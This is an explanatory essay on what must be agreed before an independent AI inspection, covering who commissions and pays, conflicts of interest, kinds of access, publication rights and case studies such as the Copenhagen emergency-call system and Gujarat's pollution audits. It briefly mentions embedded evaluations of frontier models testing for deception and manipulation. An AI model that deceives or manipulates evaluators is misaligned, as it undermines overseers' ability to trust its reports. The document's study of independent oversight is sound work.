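# What must be settled before an independent AI inspection: who commissions it, conflicts of interest, intellectual property, access and publication

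## What is an independent AI inspection, and why do its terms have to be agreed first?

An independent AI inspection is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by people who did not build the system. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a tool that flags suspicious hospital scans, or a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An inspector may check whether the system performs as its maker claims, treats some groups of people worse than others, or meets a legal standard, or whether the company that runs it follows its own safety rules.

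Many laws and researchers use the word "audit" rather than "inspection". Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament began requiring company directors to give investors audited accounts. Financial auditors have since developed standards and professional bodies, so an auditor and a client rarely have to negotiate from scratch what the auditor may see. AI inspectors have few such standards or bodies to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers of the most capable models let outsiders see non-public material, they typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely learns. Such an inspection begins with a negotiation, and the agreed terms limit what the inspector can find.

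### The parties

The commissioner asks for the inspection and sets its purpose. The payer funds it, and the inspector carries it out. The inspected party is the developer, vendor or user organisation whose system or practices the inspector examines. The affected public is everyone whose life the system affects, including people who have never heard of it.

An inspection can involve several separate parties. Suppose a city council worries about a program that ranks applicants for social housing. The council commissions an inspection, a charitable foundation pays for it, a university team carries it out, and the software company that built the program gives the team access to its systems. The inspection also concerns the applicants, who are affected by the ranking, and the housing association that uses the program. Before the inspection starts, somebody has to decide whether the team may also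 examine how the association's staff act on the ranking.

In practice the roles often overlap, and it can be hard to say simply who pays for an inspection or who the report is for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week inspection of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, inspects OpenAI without charging a fee, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices and desks. The complete findings go to a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and the public gets a version from which OpenAI may ask to have material removed.

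### Internal, customer, invited and uninvited examinations

Several quite different activities go by the name of audit or evaluation. They differ in who starts them and who can stop them.

In an internal review, an organisation's own staff examine its system. They know the system best and can see nearly all of it, but their employer decides what happens to their findings. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a workshop report, describes the standard practice by quoting Rumman Chowdhury of the company Humane Intelligence: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Some firms separate their internal audit department from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues consider even these departments not independent enough to reassure outsiders, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about manufacturers that certify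 their own work. An internal review can give an independent inspector valuable evidence, but it cannot replace the inspection.

A customer can also inspect an AI system. A hospital about to buy a diagnostic tool may ask the vendor for test results, try the tool on its own records and write a right of inspection into the purchase contract. Its leverage is strongest before it signs, because the vendor still wants the sale. But the hospital will mostly want to know whether the tool suits its wards, and after installing it, the hospital is partly checking its own decision to buy. Many customers also lack the staff to run an inspection. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible shared audits would let companies and government agencies rely on one assessment instead of each attempting their own.

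An invited third-party inspection is carried out by a body that neither built the AI system nor plans to buy it. The inspected party gives the inspector access to material that the public cannot see, sometimes because the law requires it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, expects such assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's own expertise. These aims suit a company that wants a second opinion, but a regulator that suspects a breach might order an inspection under the same name and need a very different scope. This is one reason to put the purpose in writing.

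Some outside researchers study AI systems without asking anyone's permission. Their method comes from the audit study in the social sciences. In a 2004 study described by Mökander, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published an algorithmic audit in the same tradition, which found that systems that classify faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Researchers who work this way have no obligations to the inspected party and can publish as they please, but they usually cannot examine the system's inner workings to learn why it behaves as it does.

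### Kinds of access, and what "code" means

With black-box access, an inspector can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. White-box access lets the inspector examine the inside of the system, such as its code and trained parameters. Documentary access covers records about the system, such as design documents, descriptions of the training data and internal test results, and may include interviews with staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls documentary access "outside-the-box" and uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities a language model gives to its possible next words.

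An inspector with black-box access to a program that scores job applications can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. White-box access would let the inspector use the program's internal calculations to search for applications that make it fail, and perhaps trace the failure to its source. The records might show that the developer trained the program on ten years of one firm's hiring decisions, which would be hard to learn from the scores or the parameters.

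Casper and colleagues consider black-box testing weak on its own, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the tester cannot study the model separately from any filters placed around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The two positions are broadly compatible, since an inspector needs at least black-box access and needs more for many questions.

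The word "code" needs care. In an ordinary program, the rules that determine the output stand in the source code, where one programmer wrote them and another can read them. A learned system gets its behaviour from training, in which software adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. A request to "see the code" of such a system could refer to several things:

- the training code, meaning the programs that prepared the data and ran the training;
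- the surrounding software, such as the standing instructions to a chatbot, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the search tools it draws on;
- the trained parameters, or weights, which are the adjusted numbers themselves and hold most of what the system has learned;
- the training data, which is not code at all, though it explains much of what the weights came to be.

An inspector who reads all the training code still does not know how the finished model will score a given applicant. Someone with only the weights can run the model but may not know what data it was trained on. The surrounding software matters too, because changing a model's instructions or filters can change its behavior even if its weights stay the same.

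Specialists classify these items differently. Casper and colleagues put weights under white-box access, but source code and training data under outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts weights, training procedure and source code as white-box, but typically not training data. A contract that promises "white-box access" or "code review" therefore guarantees little unless it lists the items it covers.

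Time also belongs on that list. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the time frame as a separate dimension of access, alongside the model and information about it. The paper notes that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a schedule like that, a three-day argument about scope would take up about half the inspection.

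### Why the terms come first

Terms left open when an inspection begins tend to be settled in the inspected party's favor, because it controls everything the inspector needs, including the accounts, the documents and the engineers' time. By then the inspector has hired people and designed tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest audit in their scheme would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months $1 million or more, though they stress that these estimates are very uncertain. If a dispute over an internal test report breaks out in week four, the inspected party can wait, while the inspector can either give way or leave with the money spent and little to publish.

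OpenAI's current pilots show this happening to a loosely worded promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. When OpenAI announced the arrangements in November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described them as much more restrictive, and Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and the board committee.

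Beforehand, Transluce did secure the right to tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces a parallel project with six evaluators over four months, calls a similar right an essential part of the arrangement. Such a right does not give an inspector access to any files, but it lets the inspector make refusals public, and it would have been hard to obtain after the first refusal.

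Early agreement also helps because, before the tests run, neither side can tell whom a publication rule or pass mark will favour. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists do, so that they cannot adjust the standard to fit preliminary findings.

The parties don't need to settle every detail in advance. Important problems may appear only during the inspection, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to stay free to adjust the scope. The parties can still agree beforehand on who may ask for a change, who decides and how quickly. Negotiating early makes it easy for an inspector to walk away, but this gives them less leverage if the company can readily find someone more accommodating. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping around for such inspectors.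 Standard terms would also benefit companies because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, both sides would spend less time negotiating.

### Access against independence

Inspectors see more when the inspected party cooperates, but depending on that cooperation makes them less free. This trade-off affects all these terms. Mökander finds the problem in Michael Power's 1997 book on financial auditing, *The Audit Society*: auditing presupposes that the two sides operate independently, yet audits work best when they collaborate. Safety auditors face this problem in practice, because they rely on the active cooperation of the organisations they examine and often struggle to get the evidence they need.

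The conversations that let an inspector understand a company also make the inspector less detached from it. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, described both effects to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. He thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are no more use to them than none. But he said that auditors with a badge, a desk and a place at Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, and then find it difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called such a setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

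The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, as well as full editorial control, protection from retaliation and funding that would continue after an unfavourable result. These demands are compatible, but the trade-off between access and independence is steepest where the company can withdraw access at will. Brundage and colleagues report that this is the situation for most outside work on frontier models, because participation is voluntary and evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. Access already guaranteed by a contract or statute does not depend on goodwill in the same way.

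Even a good contract leaves an evaluator somewhat dependent on the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the prospect of future access can influence a current evaluation, and that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, cannot address this. The objection seems right for a contract that covers a single inspection, because an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be lenient. A longer engagement, or a law requiring companies to admit inspectors they did not choose, might weaken that motive.

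### The questions to settle

People who draw up terms for inspections keep arriving at similar headings. *Audit Cards* (2025), which offers a checklist for documenting audits, includes questions about how an organisation found its auditors, what relationships they have with it and whether anyone disclosed these publicly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for scoping, a secure environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether an AI system deserves trust, makes such questions an explicit first step, and the audits that frontier AI companies have promised raise them again. They are:

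- What should a checklist of pre-conditions contain, and how does one work in a real case?
- Who commissions the inspection, who pays for it, and does the money change the findings?
- Which conflicts of interest should disqualify an inspector?
- What may the inspector examine, and what happens if that narrows after work begins?
- How can the parties protect intellectual property without emptying the inspection?
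- What can an inspector establish without permission to review the code?
- Who decides what the public gets to read, and when?
- Which of these terms do laws and public commitments already fix?
- What should the parties have in writing before the start, and which problems has nobody yet solved?

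## What does the Z-Inspection checklist ask, and how did it work in Copenhagen?

Computer scientists at Goethe University Frankfurt began work on Z-Inspection in late 2018. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) recall in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* that the founders could judge a system's technical properties but not its practical use or the ethical problems it raised, so they recruited ethicists and specialists from the relevant fields. Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues published the process in June 2021 as *Z-Inspection®*.

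The team assesses a system against guidelines that a European Commission expert group issued in April 2019. Under these guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) underlie seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability.

An inspection has three phases: set-up, assess and resolve. During set-up, the team checks the pre-conditions, recruits its experts and decides which parts of the system and its surroundings to cover. In the assess phase, the organisation that develops or deploys the system (the use-case owner) explains it in workshops. The experts write scenarios of how people will use it, list in their own words the problems they see, and match each problem to the principles and requirements. They also look for evidence behind the owner's claims. The team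 treats a claim without evidence as an assumption and records it as a possible risk. In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations and, where necessary, a plan for monitoring the system.

### The set-up questions

In lecture slides from December 2024, Zicari, who leads the initiative, lists the preconditions as a series of questions. The team first asks who requested the inspection and why, since the purpose shapes the scope.

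The team next asks whom the inspection is relevant for. This usually includes more people than the requester, and the answer affects whom the team recruits. In a medical case, the clinicians who use a tool and the patients whose treatment depends on it have different concerns. The team also asks whether the inspection is mandatory or only recommended, because an owner who volunteered can withdraw.

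Zicari then has the team separate necessary conditions from sufficient ones. Good accuracy, for instance, might be necessary to call a diagnostic tool trustworthy, but not sufficient. The team also has to establish how the owner will use the results and, separately, whether they will be public or private, since a hospital could publish a report without acting on it.

The remaining questions cover conflicts of interest, which stakeholders the team has left out and why, and whether anyone will repeat the inspection later, perhaps with different participants. A repeat may be necessary because developers retrain models and staff change how they use them.

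Vetter and colleagues add the owner's intellectual property to this first step. The owner may want the experts to sign non-disclosure agreements or leave certain information out of their publications. In the initiative's experience, raising all this at the start sets expectations on both sides and shows which experts the team will need. The slides include no question about payment, perhaps because the initiative takes no fees. Anyone who uses the list for a paid inspection would have to add one.

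### Which failed conditions stop an inspection

An early version of the process came with a rule for deciding whether to go ahead. It appears in the Frankfurt Big Data Lab's *Z-inspection*, an undated online post that cites a talk from October 2019. The rule has three conditions:

1. The inspectors have no conflict of interest with the organisation they will examine.
2. They have none with the vendors of the tools or frameworks they will use in the inspection.
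3. The team has assessed its own potential bias.

If all three hold, the result is a "GO". If the second fails, the inspection can still go ahead with restricted use of the tools in question. If the first or the third fails, the result is a "NoGO".

The difference between the first two conditions makes sense, because a team can replace a testing toolkit that a member's employer sells but can't remove its ties to the hospital it is examining. The third condition is harder to apply, because the post sets no threshold for disqualifying bias and the team has to judge itself.

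The rule covers only conflicts and bias, so it would not stop an inspection whose owner refuses to publish the results, or one that leaves out patients without giving a reason. Later descriptions of the process are also less strict. In his 2024 slides, Zicari tells the team to define the implications if a condition fails, but does not say which failures should end the inspection. In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) call the absence of conflicts a cornerstone of an independent assessment. But if they discover a conflict during the work, they record it and tell whoever commissioned the inspection. This is practical when half the work is done, but it leaves the decision to someone who may be hoping for a good result.

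### What the initiative learned about money and vendors

By 2023 the initiative had assessed four AI systems for healthcare and one for environmental monitoring. Its members do this work as part of their research or volunteer their time. According to Vetter and colleagues, members receive no compensation, and the systems' owners give no money to the participants or the initiative.

An owner therefore cannot threaten to withhold a fee, but Vetter and colleagues found that volunteers had limited time and that their contributions varied in quantity and quality. The teams had too few qualified experts available to carry out code reviews, security reviews or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. A code review might therefore have been impossible even if an owner had given the team access to its code.

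Some owners had bought all or part of their system from an outside company. The initiative decided to keep such vendors off the assessment team, and it asked for a declaration that the owner had no involvement with the vendor that could create a conflict of interest. In some cases the owner also agreed to handle all communication between the vendor and the team. Vetter and colleagues trace these policies mainly to an assessment of a product already on sale. They thought its developers' commercial interests and intellectual property concerns could conflict with the aims of the process.

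When the team reaches the vendor only through the owner, the vendor cannot lobby the team. But the owner passes on both the questions and the answers, and has its own interest in how the answers sound. It may also miss the point of a technical question when passing it on. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the narrative about how their system would be used and whom it would affect. They therefore want owners to make precise claims that the team can check against evidence.

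### The Copenhagen emergency calls

Copenhagen's emergency medical service answers calls to 112, the emergency number, and about 1% of them concern a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Dispatchers had been missing roughly a quarter of these arrests, which went unrecognised until the ambulance arrived. The chance of survival falls by about 10% with every minute without resuscitation, and a dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to begin chest compressions.

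A team led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, of the emergency service and the University of Copenhagen, worked with a start-up company on an AI system that listens to each call, transcribes it and alerts the dispatcher if the words suggest a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can follow or ignore the alert. The service began using the system in autumn 2020. Zicari dates the assessment from September 2020 to March 2021, so the system was going into use or already in use when the experts examined it.

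The account by Zicari and colleagues gives the following answers to the set-up questions.

| Question | Answer in Copenhagen |
|---|---|
| Who requested the inspection? | The Z-Inspection experts and Blomberg's team agreed on it together. The account names no outside commissioner. |
| Why? | To study whether AI could save more lives, to judge how trustworthy this use of it was, and to make recommendations |
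| For whom is it relevant? | Dispatchers, paramedics, callers, patients and their families, Blomberg's team, the vendor, the head of the emergency service and the regional health system |
| Is it mandatory? | No |
| How will the owner use the results? | As advice, which it is free to reject |
| Are the results public? | Yes. The preliminary findings appeared in an open-access journal in July 2021. |
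| Are there conflicts of interest? | The experts saw a possible conflict on the vendor's side. Blomberg's team declared that it had none with the vendor. |
| Who is left out? | The vendor |
| Will anyone repeat the inspection? | The experts planned a further paper with their final results, but they set no date for a new inspection. |

The experts had no direct contact with the vendor and signed no non-disclosure agreement with it. Because of this, and because the details of the implementation were proprietary, they treated the system as a black box. The vendor had published a description of its model, but the published results came from a model trained on different data. Without an agreement, the experts had no duty to the company to keep their findings confidential, but they also worked without the people who knew most about how the model worked.

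The experts relied on workshops and interviews with Blomberg's team, on the medical literature and on two studies of the system's performance. They had less than black-box access in the usual sense, since the account describes no test in which they fed the system their own inputs. They also couldn't rebuild and train the model themselves, because the software was proprietary and the calls contained personal data.

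The interviews did reveal much about the design. Background noise had caused many false alarms in an earlier version, because a passing bus or a dragged chair could sound like agonal breathing, the laboured gasps that often accompany a cardiac arrest. The designers therefore made the system disregard background noise, even though some noises were good evidence of an arrest. They also accepted more false alarms so that the system would miss fewer arrests. The experts could find no justification for the balance the designers chose.

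### What the two studies showed

Blomberg and his co-authors first ran the model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, including 918 for cardiac arrests that qualified for the analysis. Zicari gives the main results in his slides on the case. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests and the dispatchers 72.5%. The model correctly gave no alarm on 97.3% of the other calls, while the dispatchers were right about 98.8% of them. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

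Because nearly all calls are about something other than a cardiac arrest, the small difference between 97.3% and 98.8% leads to many more false alarms. At these rates, across the whole set, the model would find about 770 arrests and raise some 2,900 false alarms, while the dispatchers would find about 670 and raise some 1,300. About one in five of the model's alarms was correct, compared with one in three of the dispatchers'.

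This study suggested that the model could help, but it could not show how dispatchers would respond to an alert. Blomberg and his co-authors tested that in a randomised trial of 5,242 calls, which began in September 2018. They compared calls in which the model alerted the dispatcher with calls in which it did not. The model was again more sensitive than the dispatchers alone, but its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests. The service put the system into operation before the trial's results appeared in print in January 2021.

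The experts could check part of this evidence. The trial's researchers gave them an aggregated and anonymised dataset without audio. It included the length of the call, the caller's age and sex, when the dispatcher and the system each recognised the arrest, and whether the arrest later proved to be real. The experts reproduced the trial's findings from these data. Their check could have caught an error in the analysis, but not a mistake in how the service collected or labelled the calls.

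### What the experts could conclude

Zicari and colleagues list ten ethical issues, several of them serious. The system had not significantly improved the recognition of cardiac arrests, so its value was unclear. Nobody had specified whether dispatchers should defer to an alert or had to justify ignoring one. Callers did not know that an AI system was listening. The system also missed more arrests when the caller spoke no Danish, had a heavy dialect, or was not beside the patient. The experts learned this in a workshop, but they could not measure the effect on ethnic minorities because the test data did not record race or ethnicity.

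Some legal questions also remained unresolved. Blomberg's team told the experts that the system had no CE certification as a medical device, and the experts advised the team to ask the Danish authorities whether the system needed it. The experts did not assess whether the system complied with the law, but reported the team's statement that it had followed the applicable laws.

The other recommendations were also preliminary. The experts wanted the system to explain its alerts to dispatchers. They suggested training it on data that better represented the population or, failing that, warning dispatchers when a call was unlike those in the training data. They also recommended giving future callers and patients a say in the system's redesign and studying how the dispatchers' questions affect the model's output.

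The most important question was why the alerts had made no difference, and the experts could offer only hypotheses. Dispatchers might distrust the system, they might have learned to ignore it after so many false alarms, or the alert might be too easy to overlook. The vendor's code could have helped to show which words set off an alert, but the experts would have needed to study the dispatchers to explain how they reacted to one. Blomberg's team had not compared the performance of individual dispatchers, partly because it did not want to jeopardise their cooperation. Vetter and colleagues later named the lack of specialists in human behaviour and human–machine interaction as a gap in the initiative's past assessments. Such specialists might have been more useful in Copenhagen than access to the model.

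The account seems to contradict itself about whether dispatchers helped to design the system. It describes several workshops in which they helped to design the alert, but under one of the ethical issues it says they were not involved in the design of the system. Perhaps the authors do not count the alert as part of the system. The apparent contradiction matters for one of their hypotheses, which is that the alert failed because dispatchers had helped to design it.

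### How independent was the assessment?

Zicari and colleagues describe the assessors in their abstract as an independent team, but later in the article they call the work a self-assessment that independent experts conducted jointly with the owner. Two of the article's 40 authors, Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen, belonged to the Copenhagen emergency service. Blomberg's team had specified the requirements for the system and supplied its training data. He was also the first author of both performance studies, and his team was the experts' main source of information about the design, so much of the evidence came from the people whose system was being assessed.

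The article discloses this by listing the two authors' affiliations under the title. Its conflict-of-interest statement names two other authors who worked for companies and declares that the rest had no commercial or financial relationships that might count as a conflict. Such a statement does not cover authors' professional interest in the success of their own project.

Under the Frankfurt lab's early rule, an inspection would presumably have been a "NoGO" if an inspector worked for the inspected organisation. The Copenhagen assessment passes only if Blomberg and Christensen count as participating stakeholders and the others as the inspectors. That distinction is hard to maintain under the published process, because Vetter and colleagues recommend an assessment team of about fifteen people, including two use-case owners.

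It also seems inconsistent to exclude the vendor because of its interests but include the owner, which had interests too. Zicari and colleagues list profit and reputation among the vendor's motives, but they also list reputational gains among the hospital system's. The emergency service had commissioned the model and was already using it. The better argument for including the owner is that it had the data and knew how the dispatchers worked. Without it, the experts would have had very little to assess.

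Two people from the emergency service co-authored the article, which questions whether their system does any good, whether it discriminates and whether it needed a certificate it did not have. Joint work can evidently produce candid criticism, which counts in favour of the arrangement. But an organisation that volunteers for such an inspection is probably more open than most, so we can learn little from this case about how the process would work with a reluctant one.

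The initiative's other work has the same ambiguity. Vetter and colleagues state that they conducted all five assessments as self-assessments together with the owners, but in the same paper they refer to "independent third-party assessments". Readers who saw only the second phrase would probably think the owner just grants access and waits for the verdict. In Copenhagen, the outside experts were financially independent of the owner but relied on it for most of their information about the system.

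### Good faith, and later uses

The initiative acknowledges that the process relies on the owners' good-faith cooperation, which Vetter and colleagues call an inherent limitation. Owners have to request the assessment, provide the relevant information and carry out the recommendations. They might withhold information or ignore the results if they fear a bad outcome. Zicari and colleagues also acknowledge that the process relies on owners to carry out the recommendations, though they expect organisations that take part voluntarily to be open to change. Vetter and colleagues compare the process to scientific peer review and stress that the initiative does not certify systems.

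Good answers to the set-up questions can only partly reduce this risk. An owner can agree in writing to publish the results and still withhold an awkward test report from the experts. They would notice only if other evidence pointed to it, much as the trial in Copenhagen contradicted the hopes raised by the earlier study.

In 2021 a team of more than 40 experts also used the process to assess a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients. They identified over 50 issues, often describing the same problem in the vocabulary of different professions, and had to write a language-processing program to help group them. Vetter and colleagues now recommend teams of 10 to 20.

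The first use of Z-Inspection outside medicine was a pilot in the Dutch province of Fryslân from April to September 2022. The initiative worked with the province and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a unit of the Dutch interior ministry, to assess the province's algorithm for mapping heathland from satellite images, which helps officials monitor nature reserves. They combined the process with an assessment of fundamental rights. The ministry unit called the results "of great importance for the entire Dutch government", though it was not neutral, since it was a partner in the pilot.

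Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, describes the process to public administrations. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests that assessments of this kind could help prepare for the organisational and administrative work of complying with the European Union's AI law. The process itself only gives advice and does not certify anything.

Zicari and colleagues concluded from Copenhagen that independent experts should be able to assess a system before anyone deploys it. The initiative has also worked at that earlier stage, helping developers design their systems. A recent case is a tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. Genetic risk scores add up the small effects of many DNA variants, and the tool shows which genes and variants contribute most. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) examined the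 tool's medical, technical, ethical and legal aspects and added a human rights assessment that follows a Council of Europe method.

Researchers at the Graduate School of Data Science of Seoul National University built the tool. Five of the paper's 16 authors, including Zicari, work at the same school. Beuthan and colleagues present their work as co-design, which is easier with the developers nearby. Under the early stop-or-go rule, a hospital that later wanted an independent inspection of the finished tool would have to find inspectors without such ties to the school.

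## Who commissions and pays for the inspection, and does it change the findings?

Unlike Z-Inspection's members, most inspectors need an income from the work, and the money often comes from someone with a stake in the result. Even when a court orders an inspection, the inspected company may still choose and pay the inspector. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ran its pollution audits this way, and a trial there provides the best evidence on whether such arrangements affect what inspectors report.

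### Five arrangements

An inspector of an AI system usually works under one of five arrangements. The table shows the typical pattern for each, though a contract or law can change any entry.

| Arrangement | Who sets the questions? | Who can end the work? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires the inspector | The developer and the inspector, by negotiation | Either of them. The developer can also cut off access. | The developer, and anyone else the contract names |
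| A customer or deploying body hires the inspector | The customer, within what the vendor lets it examine | The customer. The vendor can obstruct the work unless the purchase contract guarantees access. | The customer |
| A regulator appoints the inspector | The regulator, or the law it enforces | The regulator | The regulator, and usually the company |
| A pooled fund or a foundation pays | The fund, the inspector or both | The fund can stop paying. The company can refuse access unless a law or contract obliges it to cooperate. | The fund, and often the public |
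| Nobody commissions the inspection | The inspector | The inspector. The company can block the accounts used for testing. | The public |

The company that controls the system can often stop an inspection even if it pays nothing, because it controls access, as OpenAI does in Transluce's case. Outside funding removes the threat of a withheld fee, but it doesn't give inspectors access.

When a customer pays for the inspection, the limitation is different, because the customer is mainly interested in its own use of the system. An employer that buys a hiring tool wants to know whether the tool works lawfully for its own vacancies, and has little reason to pay for an answer about other employers' applicants. A regulator can ask about applicants across employers, but it needs staff who know what to ask.

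### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

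The formal rules were strict. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

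The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
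4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the college engineers to a sample of these plants too, to compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

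Under the old system, the auditors greatly understated pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter in boiler smoke, whereas 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

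The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

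Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Why payment alone may not explain the result

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, they can pick lenient ones. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. If the fee is raised but there are no back-checks, an auditor can keep the extra money without doing the measurements.

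Two comparisons in the data give some indication of the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently had a back-check. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Still, both suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy accounted for part of the improvement, so an AI programme that copied only the central fund might achieve less.

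### What carries over to AI

AI inspectors probably have the same motive to be lenient, since they may also hope for more work from the company they inspect. Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth wherever the inspected party hires them, but caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

The remedies are harder to apply to AI. A back-check needs something a second person can measure again. An engineer could return to the same chimney within days, and a second AI inspector could rerun a fixed test on a stored version of a model. But inspectors of frontier companies also judge whether a safety argument is convincing or whether staff follow the company's rules, and two competent people may honestly disagree about that. The company may also have changed the model since the first inspection.

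Random assignment needs enough inspectors to choose from. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues call the small supply of frontier AI auditors one of the most urgent problems. An AI inspector also needs far longer than a day to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor for more than a year where learning about a client is costly. This would save time but also give the two sides longer to become friendly.

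Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but reserved these penalties mainly for the worst offenders. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, presumably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. An AI company that faces no penalty may read an honest report and change nothing. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly says that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other measures, such as a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find.

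### An inspection the company paid for: pymetrics

pymetrics sold a test for screening job applicants. Applicants played a set of online games, and a model compared their play with that of an employer's successful staff. The company said that it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before use. Under this American guideline, the pass rate of any racial or gender group should be at least 80% of the rate of the group that does best. If half of the white applicants pass, for instance, at least 40% of the Black applicants should pass too.

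In 2020 the company paid a team at Northeastern University, led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson, to test this claim. The university's web page *Algorithm Audits* publishes the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. This is unusual, and it lets outsiders judge the terms.

pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit, in three instalments, and also covered the cost of computing. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that taking the money would raise legitimate doubts about their objectivity. But they worried that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. After consulting other academics, they accepted the money on condition that it went to the university as a grant, not to team members personally, and that all of it arrived before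 they delivered their findings.

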